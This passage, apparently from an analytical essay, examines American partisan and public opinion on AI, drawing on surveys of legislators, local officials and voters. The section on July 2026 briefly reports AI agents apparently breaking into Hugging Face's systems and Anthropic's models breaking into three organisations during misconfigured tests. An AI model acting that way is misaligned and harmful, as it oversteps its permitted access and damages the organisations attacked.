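| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
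| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Legislators in both parties were worried about AI in general. They disagreed about how government should respond, and about uses such as policing and defence, which already divided them. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies than Democrats did. But on specific questions about ethics or economic competitiveness, both parties were about equally willing to listen to academics.

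The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be due to chance. The survey therefore can't show that the parties agreed on privacy or disagreed about jobs. The gaps on police use and weapons are large enough to take seriously. But the response rate was about 2%, so the offices that answered may have been unusually interested in AI.

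Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment software involved all four triggers. Courts use the software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Republican representative Greg Chaney sponsored the bill, which originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that the software could introduce racial bias, but not everyone accepted this definition of the problem. One representative denied that the bias existed. A speaker for the state's criminal defence lawyers said that the unfairness of cash bail was real, while bias in the software was theoretical.

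Chaney and his allies then shifted their emphasis to transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The amended bill dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased and gave the public access to the documents behind it, with no exception for trade secrets.

The bill had help from an unusual stakeholder, the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. These companies lose business when courts release more people without bail. The coalition's head helped draft the bill and testified for it, so Republicans could regulate a new technology and side with an established industry at the same time.

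The policy area shifted too. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it made the issue about how government uses software instead of how it treats criminals. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic *subsystem shopping*, which means looking for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

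Colorado's debates over two AI bills show how quickly party divisions can change. In 2021 insurers fought civil rights and consumer groups over a bill on AI in insurance pricing. The debate centred on racial discrimination, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later the legislature considered a bill to pause police and school purchases of facial recognition. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The pause was the stricter measure, so a simple dislike of strong regulation can't explain those Republicans' votes.

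The theory is still easier to apply after a vote than before one. Someone trying to explain why legislators split has four triggers to choose from and will usually find one that fits. The study also covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any that failed because the parties disagreed. A better test would classify new bills by their triggers before the vote and check whether the classification predicts the result.

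The parties can also agree less than a vote suggests. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that Democrats had accepted the first law as a step toward stronger rules, while Republicans had accepted it as a light rule that implicitly approved of the technology. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws may have hidden a similar disagreement, since senators can agree that states should be free to regulate without agreeing on what the rules should be.

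### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The legislators answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and AI became much more prominent. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release, and 504 in 2023, after it.

Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The partisan gap halved, from 32 points to 16, in a year when AI was getting far more attention. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

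On climate change, more attention brought more politicians into the news and eventually widened the gap between the parties. These officials, by contrast, seem to have been reacting to a new product and the discussion around it, at a time when national party leaders had given them little to disagree about. Hatz and colleagues studied only a single year and can't rule out other influences during it, but the result suggests that attention alone doesn't have to divide the parties.

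As in the states, Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but differed more over policy. Democrats gave more support to many measures, from bias audits of hiring software to higher corporate taxes. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so many would presumably need guidance when a concrete proposal reached them. If that guidance came from their parties, they could divide quickly.

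### How far the climate comparison goes

As with climate change before Kyoto, people in both parties can accept that AI poses a danger while no one is proposing a costly remedy. Once someone does, politicians who dislike the remedy have a reason to play down the danger. National leaders have also started to give the subject partisan meaning. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the U.S. government later renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If Republicans come to hear "AI safety" as a Democratic phrase, they may respond to warnings that use it as they did to Gore's.

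The change could take less than twenty years. When COVID-19 arrived, many Republican leaders first dismissed it and then reversed course, and Republican opinion shifted with them. The parties' messages later diverged, and the public divided too, much faster than it had over climate change.

The comparison between AI and climate change is weaker when it comes to industry. Fossil fuel companies had an obvious interest in opposing climate policy, and conservative organisations worked alongside them. At first, AI had no such settled alliance between an industry and a party. In Idaho an established industry wanted regulation. In Colorado the developers of facial recognition opposed regulation almost alone, while some of the police who used their products wanted a pause. Jacobson and colleagues report that AI companies' lobbying has since become better coordinated, so this difference may not last.

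Both parties also contain prominent critics of AI companies or of federal efforts to shield them from state laws, including the 17 Republican governors who opposed the moratorium. A Republican voter can hear a warning about AI from someone she votes for, as she could about the climate when McCain was working on legislation. This protection against AI becoming a party issue would weaken if those Republicans stopped speaking out or reporters stopped quoting them.

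No politician is yet as closely identified with warnings about AI as Gore was with warnings about the climate. The politician most identified with AI may be Trump, who wants to develop it quickly. If so, the out-party mechanism would work in the opposite direction from the climate case, and Democrats would become more worried about AI because a Republican president was promoting it.

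## Other sources of concern about AI: work, local projects, fiction and accidents

American concern about AI rose fastest in the first half of 2023, before either party's leaders had taken a clear side. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table below shows the results from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), with some events added in the last column.

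| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Since the previous survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, two weeks before the survey |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | Millions try chatbots; researchers and executives publish warnings |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | President Biden issues an executive order on AI |
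| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Trump revokes Biden's order; Vance speaks in Paris |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | The Senate rejects the moratorium on state AI laws |

(The 2021 question described AI at more length, but the 14-point jump came later, between two surveys with the same wording.)

In May 2023, senators from both parties questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about AI's risks at a Senate subcommittee hearing. But voters could not yet have learned from their party's leaders which side to take. Those leaders sent clearer signals from 2025 onwards, and overall concern did not change. Democrats and Republicans may have moved in opposite directions and left the average flat, so these figures don't rule out cue taking. They do show that concern reached its present level without a dispute between the parties. They can't show whether people were reacting to the chatbots or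 to experts' warnings about them, because both arrived in the same few months.

Other polls suggest that opinion kept changing after 2023. In December 2025, Fox News found 63% of registered voters extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. On a similar question about people's day-to-day lives, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so more than half of that rise could have come from people forming a view for the first time.

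These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now very frightened would give Pew the same answer both times but would give Fox a different one. Concern may therefore have grown stronger among people who already felt it, without spreading to many others.

Concern about AI did spread among the young. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) finds that most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults has kept rising. Tynes's *Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* reports that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited went from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Young people generally follow politics less closely than their elders, so they may have heard elite warnings later. That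 could explain why they caught up with everyone else in Pew's surveys, but not why they went further in Gallup's. The share of under-30s in Gallup's surveys who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023, 10 points below the national figure, to 47% in 2026, 8 points above it.

### Fear for jobs

A paralegal who watches a chatbot draft a contract can conclude, without hearing it from a politician, that her firm may soon want fewer paralegals. Job loss was one of the main reasons for concern when Pew first asked in 2021. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and among under-30s from 61% to 73%. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a faster rise among young adults, from 62% to 75% in one year.

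In an interview with NBC in early 2026, President Trump told people the opposite. He compared warnings about AI and jobs with earlier warnings about the internet and robots, and said that smart people end up "doing great". Newsmax's *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026), which reports the interview, also notes that AI industry leaders have acknowledged that some jobs will probably disappear. People who expect job losses therefore disagree with the president but agree with these industry leaders.

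The evidence is weak that concern about AI comes from people's own experience, which would make those it had harmed the most worried. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 survey, 53% of voters said AI hadn't made much difference in their lives, 26% said it had helped them and 20% said it had harmed them. Among voters under 30, 45% said it had helped and 28% said it had harmed, yet young people's concern was rising fastest. Three months later, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States, but only 30% thought it hurt their own lives, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

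Occupation doesn't seem to matter much either. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025 and found no significant relationship between occupation and support for regulating AI. If fear of losing a job were driving people's views, we would expect some difference between office workers and plumbers, for example, though support for regulation isn't the same as that fear.

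So most people who worry about jobs are predicting what will happen to the country, not describing something that has happened to them. They may still have reached that prediction on their own. A student who finds that a chatbot does her coursework well can be grateful for the help and also conclude that an employer won't need her. That would explain why young people report more benefit than harm yet are so worried, though the polls don't measure this reasoning directly.

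One study did ask people how they thought AI would affect the economy. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a preprint of the *Public Opinion Quarterly* study that Dolan summarised. They asked whether AI would raise or lower prices and wages, whether firms would hire more people or fewer, and whether AI would complement workers or replace them. They ran the survey in November 2023 (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*).

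The researchers then used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who answer many questions in a similar way. The method assumes that each person belongs to one of $K$ hidden groups, and that once we know her group, her answer to one question tells us nothing more about her answer to another. The chance of a particular set of answers $y_1, \dots, y_J$ is then

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_J) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_j \mid k)$$

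where $\pi_k$ is the share of people in group $k$. A computer finds the group sizes and answer patterns that best fit the data. The researchers choose the number of groups and give them names afterwards, so the groups are a convenient summary and may not be sharply separate kinds of people.

Borwein and her colleagues settled on four types. Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, and Substituters think it will replace them. Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects people predict, and Uncertains don't know what to expect. Substituters were significantly more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. More generally, people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay job losses over policies to help workers adapt, such as retraining.

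The types also differed in how they voted, and beliefs about AI's effects already followed party lines, even though Biden had issued his executive order only days or weeks before the survey and neither party had campaigned on AI. People had probably extended views they already held about business, unions and government to AI. The Substituters' preferences support this reading, since restricting immigration is usually a Republican cause and taxing automation is not, so they can't have taken the whole combination from either party.

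A single survey can't show which came first, though. Someone may have voted Democratic because she feared for her job, or learned from Democrats over many years to expect companies to replace workers when they can. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a new project by Magistro that should help. The project will run four surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months, because no existing dataset tracks how these beliefs change.

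### Children and chatbots

Parents can also form a view of AI from what they see at home. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. She sued the company that made it, and in September 2025 she told a Senate subcommittee what had happened. In this case, a parent was telling politicians about the danger. But most parents who know the story heard it from journalists or from politicians who took up the cause, so it could have spread concern in the way either explanation describes.

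There is little polling evidence on how much parenthood matters. In Fox's January survey, 29% of mothers said AI had harmed them, compared with 20% of all voters. But 46% of fathers said it had helped them, compared with 26% of all voters. If watching children use chatbots were a strong source of concern, it should affect fathers too. In most of these polls, women are warier of AI than men whether or not they have children, so the mothers' answers may have little to do with being mothers.

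Concern about chatbots in general is widespread, and not only in the United States. Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,454 Canadians for *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* and found that over 70% worried about each major chatbot risk on their list, including 81% about misinformation and 79% about privacy violations. When people say they worry about almost every risk a survey names, it is hard to tell which risks, if any, first made them uneasy.

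### Opposition to data centres

The buildings that house AI's computers are easier to have an opinion about than AI is. A resident can ask how much water a data centre will use and what it will do to her electricity bill, and she can do so without any view on whether the models inside are dangerous. Balara (2026), in *Voters question whether AI’s promise outweighs its risks*, reports that 71% of voters oppose AI data centres in their own area, while 52% favour building them in remote ones. If the same voters answered both questions, at least

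$$71 + 52 - 100 = 23\%$$

must oppose a data centre near them and favour one somewhere else. For them the objection is mainly to the location.

dwealth.news' *Here Comes the AI Blowback*, an investment site's commentary and not a strong source, mentions reports of 142 protests in 42 states by 18 July 2026. It describes Republicans and Democrats alike facing voters angry about electricity rates, water, noise and subsidies to companies. On that account, the politicians were responding to local anger. The demonstrations were apparently coordinated, however, so activists must have done some of the work of turning separate complaints into a national cause.

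Local opposition may also change what people think of AI itself. Someone who attends a council meeting about her water supply could leave distrusting AI companies in general. Researchers could test this by asking people near a proposed site about AI before and after a company announces it, and comparing their answers with those of people further away. Unless they find such an effect, opposition to data centres is better evidence that AI is becoming a political issue than it is an explanation for the 52% in Pew's series, since most of that group were concerned before the protests started.

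### Films and fiction

Americans had watched fictional machines turn on their makers long before they could talk to a chatbot. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. When the researchers sorted the same answers by how they described AI, 13% portrayed it as out of control or harmful and 9% as a means of progress.

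News stories were more positive about AI than the public was. In coverage from that spring to October, 55% of stories presented AI as a form of progress and 33% presented it as a danger. This counts against the idea that people had simply absorbed what journalists told them. Fiction doesn't seem to explain their pessimism either. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as dangerous, and those who mentioned a film were no more opposed to AI than those who didn't.

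Brewer and his colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Watching science fiction didn't predict any change in their support for AI by itself, but it did in combination with other habits. Their model estimates how much support changes, on a five-point scale, with each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing:

$$0.02 + 0.06N - 0.09T$$

$N$ is how often a person follows technology news and $T$ is how often she talks about new technology with people she knows, both on a scale from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day). Each step lowers support by 0.25 points for someone who talks about technology nearly every day but rarely follows the news, and raises it by 0.20 points for someone who does the reverse. Perhaps people who discuss frightening films with friends come to take them more seriously, while readers of mostly favourable news remember the friendlier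 robots. However, these combinations account for little of the difference in people's attitudes, since including them improved the model's ability to explain those attitudes by less than one percentage point.

Fiction is an even worse explanation for the timing. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, so it doesn't explain a change in 2023. It may have given people a way to picture the danger once they had another reason to think about it. In a Fox News survey in early 2026, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans (*Voters expect AI to transform our lives*). The figure was 61% among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, who would presumably be less worried if they had taken their view from him.

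What people picture when they think of AI may also be changing. In 2020, about 29% of Brewer's respondents said "robots" or something similar. The same share named chatbots in 2026, when Pew asked a slightly different question.

### Distrust of technology

Some people distrust AI because they distrust new technology in general. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 and measured four values. One was *techno-skepticism*, assessed with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". The others were general aversion to risk, individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without interference) and egalitarianism (the belief that groups in society should be more equal).

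Age, education, income, politics and other background characteristics explained 13% of the variation in whether people thought AI would benefit them. Adding the four values raised this to 27%, and raised the explained variation in support for government regulation of AI from 8% to 20%. Techno-sceptics were less supportive of using AI. Egalitarians were more supportive, although they tend to be warier of other risky technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to be fairer than human ones.

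These figures probably overstate how much values explain. Another of the statements used to measure techno-skepticism was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", and people could agree with it because they were already worried about AI. The analysis also assumed that values shape opinions of AI, not the reverse. Values change too slowly to explain a 14-point jump in eight months. They are more useful for explaining which people became concerned once ChatGPT made AI hard to ignore.

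The survey is better evidence of elites' failure to influence the public by 2021. AI researchers had been campaigning publicly against autonomous weapons, partly on ethical grounds that should have appealed to egalitarians. Yet egalitarians among the public supported such weapons more than others did. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suspect that the campaign had influenced experts without reaching ordinary people. By Zaller's reception axiom, a cue that people never hear can't change their opinions, so any unease the public felt about AI in 2021 must have come mostly from other sources.

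Conservatives in that survey were more hesitant than liberals to use AI but less supportive of government regulation of it. Brewer and colleagues also found Republicans more opposed to AI in 2020. By March 2026 Democrats were more negative about AI than Republicans, so party leaders may have influenced who is concerned even if they did little to create the concern.

### The July 2026 break-ins

July 2026 should have been a good test of whether accidents can worry people without prompting from politicians. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the company found on 20 July that its own AI agents (programs that perform tasks with little supervision) had probably carried out the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations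 during tests that the company had set up wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported.

The best before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size between two polls of a thousand people each. The big rise on this question, from 44%, came in the year before the break-ins.

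Opinion on the speed of development looks just as steady. In January, 60% of voters told Fox that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew's figure was 63% in February, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in AP-NORC's autumn poll. Differences in wording and samples could hide small changes, but a jump like the one in 2023 would probably show.

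YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, suggests the opposite. Both pollsters may be right. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and a break-in at a software company gives most people no reason to expect more trouble in theirs. YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are, and an alarming news story is more likely to affect answers to that question. A better test would repeat a question about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac's September poll included one, and 33% said that autonomous agents harming humanity concerned them more than humans using AI to do harm, while 52% said the reverse. There is no earlier reading to show whether that 33% had grown.

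Any increase would also be hard to attribute to the incidents. By late September, the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and politicians were arguing about it, so people who had become more worried could have been reacting to the company heads, the politicians or the incidents. A survey in the first week of August, before most of that happened, would have been much more informative. The available evidence suggests that the break-ins did not cause a large, general rise in concern. An important difference from Three Mile Island is that people living near the plant had to decide whether to leave their homes, while the break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face did not require the public to do anything.

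### What people learn from the news

A cue theorist could accept most of this and still object that people had to hear about AI from someone. Hardly any of the 71% who expect fewer jobs have studied the labour market. They know about layoffs and break-ins from the news, and much of that news reports predictions by executives, researchers and politicians. People who tell Fox that AI hurts the country more than it hurts them can't have learned that from their own lives.

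Brewer's study gives this objection some support. Over six months, people who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable to AI than people who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Most of the coverage was favourable, so this is what Zaller would predict. If good news made people more favourable in 2020, bad news could have made them less so in 2023. But the study measured how often people followed the news, not whose views they found in it. They may have been learning facts about what AI could do rather than taking cues from the people praising it.

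*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds systematic differences in how the two groups think AI affects firms, consumers and workers. These differences suggest that the constituents didn't borrow their reasoning from the politicians, and most people rarely hear a local councillor talk about AI anyway. They could still have borrowed it from someone they hear on the subject more often, such as a technology executive on television.

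The cue theorist also objects that unease about AI isn't yet an opinion about policy. In Fox's December 2025 survey, voters were split over who should oversee AI: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue, which Bill McInturff, one of the pollsters for NBC News, called "up for grabs". In the NBC poll, as reported by Newsmax, 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were, while 33% said neither was doing a good job and 24% said they were about the same.

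People who worry more about AI do not always see regulating it as more urgent. Young people are now at least as worried about AI as most older people, but Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 69% of voters under 30 think federal action on AI regulation is urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggests that people do have firm views about putting safety first in AI policy. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally, with these features varying at random. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. The choice between governments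 and companies made only about a quarter as much difference, as did the choice between national and international rules. People seem to have much weaker views about who should make AI safe, which leaves party leaders plenty of room to influence those views.

### Concern without a party fight in Britain

Britain's main parties have not divided over AI as visibly as America's. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Labour government that followed kept it under a slightly different name. Yet the British are not noticeably more relaxed about AI than Americans, which they should be if conflict between parties were an important source of concern. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and that the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.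 In the seven countries combined, whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference to either view.

The British favoured international rules over national ones, while Americans had no clear preference. Democrats and Republicans gave Fox opposite answers on this question, so the American average may hide this split. But people in China preferred national rules, and Lundgren and Tallberg think citizens of the leading AI powers may just be less willing to share control.

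The comparison suggests that widespread concern doesn't require a party fight, but it doesn't rule out elite influence. British leaders who broadly agreed that AI was dangerous could have persuaded supporters of every party, as American leaders did with the Vietnam War in 1964. If they did, the most politically aware people in Britain should be the most concerned. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, but knowing about AI isn't the same as political awareness.

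## Whether voters have followed party leaders on AI

The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between 2023 and June 2025 because the two parties moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share fell from about 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats, nearly closing a 13-point gap.

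People who take cues from their party might well behave like this, since a Democrat was president in 2023 and by June 2025 a Republican administration was calling AI an opportunity. But two surveys so far apart can't show whether Republicans became calmer before or after Trump returned to office. Democrats may also have felt worse about many things in 2025, not only AI. A better test needs the dates on which leaders spoke.

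### What party leaders said, and when

| Date | What leaders did |
| --- | --- |
| October 2023 | President Biden issues an executive order on AI |
| January–February 2025 | Trump revokes it; Vice President Vance speaks in Paris about AI opportunity |
| May 2025 | The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the ban |
| September 2025 | Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, says AI works against the working man |
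| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws, after Republican leaders fail a second time to get preemption through Congress |
| September 2026 | Trump rejects calls to slow AI down |
| Autumn 2026 | Trump promotes data centres while many Republican candidates back away from them |

The Senate vote gave both parties' voters the same cue, so it can't explain any gap between them. Trump's order was the first clear instruction to Republicans on a specific AI policy, and Democrats still had no equivalent. That same month, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position on preemption and said the issue hadn't reached the leadership yet, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). A Democrat who opposed preemption then could have been reacting against Trump, as Berinsky thinks Democrats reacted against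 Bush over Iraq, but was probably not copying Jeffries.

Republican voters heard politicians in their own party disagree. In the week after the order, the Washington news outlet NOTUS interviewed House Republicans who wanted states to keep a role. Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a blanket federal moratorium, and Clay Higgins of Louisiana thought the states were a good place to try out rules. Chapin Fay, a Republican strategist, had already warned the party's leaders in a memo that preemption was risky and that they shouldn't tie themselves to an unpopular industry. He based his warning on what voters would do, so some of the dissenting politicians may have been following the public.

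### Signs that voters followed

Republicans' and Democrats' views of OpenAI have diverged sharply. In 2024, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies. By May 2026 the difference was 12 points, Axios reports. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

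The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, so at least part of the change concerns technology companies in general. A wider gap also doesn't show which party's views changed. Republicans may have warmed to OpenAI because Trump embraced the industry, or Democrats may have cooled toward it for the same reason, which would be a response to an out-party cue.

Anthropic's score is harder to reconcile with cue taking. Early in 2026 the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans followed Trump's view of each AI company, Anthropic should have become less popular with them. Yet its partisan gap was only 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The most likely explanation consistent with cue taking is that few Republicans had heard about the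 dispute.

Democrats and Republicans may also have become more divided over the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast in a poll from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation based at the University of Chicago. Taken at face value, the gap grew from 5 points to 22 in four months, mostly because fewer Republicans said this.

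Could chance have done that? Suppose each poll interviewed about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29 + 0.66 \times 0.34 + 0.76 \times 0.24 + 0.54 \times 0.46}{400}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 points, so chance would seldom produce a difference larger than about 9. The observed difference is 17. Weighting the samples makes the true margin somewhat wider, but probably not that much wider.

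Differences between the pollsters are a bigger problem for this comparison than chance. YouGov and NORC recruit respondents differently, and they worded their questions differently. If the change is real, though, it is good evidence for cue taking. AI agents had broken into several companies' systems that summer and the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown, which should both have made Republicans more worried. Trump's opposition to a slowdown is one of the few things that would have made them less worried.

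Republicans also share Trump's concern about competition with countries like China. AP-NORC found them more likely than Democrats to consider it highly important, the Los Angeles Times reports. In a POLITICO poll the same month, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

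Two years earlier, the parties had agreed on a similar question. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for more cautious AI development, asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In each party, 75% chose the careful approach, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. But 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats in that poll also wanted to ban exports of powerful models to adversaries like China. Republicans were already wary of China before Trump used it as an argument against a slowdown. He may only have told them what that wariness implied for AI, which is roughly how messages work in the receive-accept-sample model.

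### Wording matters more than dates

Comparing the AP-NORC poll with an earlier one does not establish a trend, because the two findings concern different questions. University of Massachusetts pollsters, writing in the Cobb County Courier, stressed how much Democrats and Republicans agreed on regulating AI. Their poll, described in UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025), surveyed 1,000 people from 4 to 9 April 2025. Seventeen months later, AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between the parties when it asked about the speed of AI development. A person can want rules for AI without thinking it is moving too fast.

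Which party appears more supportive of AI regulation depends on the question asked, as two polls from early 2026 show. A Vanderbilt University poll found that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). In surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

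This is probably because people who answer "too little" are partly judging whoever is in office. A Republican who trusts Trump can favour regulation and also think his administration is doing enough. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38% of Republicans said the current amount of regulation was about right, compared with 13% of Democrats.

Polls by the AI Policy Institute show the same variation. In a July 2023 poll conducted by YouGov, three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In a more recent poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The table lists these polls in order and gives the gap as the Democratic figure minus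 the Republican one.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | AI could eventually threaten human existence | about 75% | about 75% | about 0 | Axios |
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | Prefer a careful approach to being first | 75% | 75% | 0 | TIME |
| June 2025 | Pew | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew Research Center |
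| Feb–Mar 2026 | Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| March 2026 | Vanderbilt | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 | Axios |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov for *The Economist* | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Government review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Star-Telegram |
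| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Pointer |

The table does not support the conclusion that the parties are splitting. The first and last rows alone would suggest it, but the rows in between vary too much, and the only question that appears twice, Annenberg's, shows hardly any change. Annenberg's first survey came after Trump's December order, so the surveys can't measure the order's effect. But Republicans did not move toward his position over the following months. The share who thought the government had done about the right amount fell from 38% to 31%, and the share who thought it had done too much rose only from 7% to 9%. Each survey included a little over 500 Republicans, so changes this small could be due to chance.

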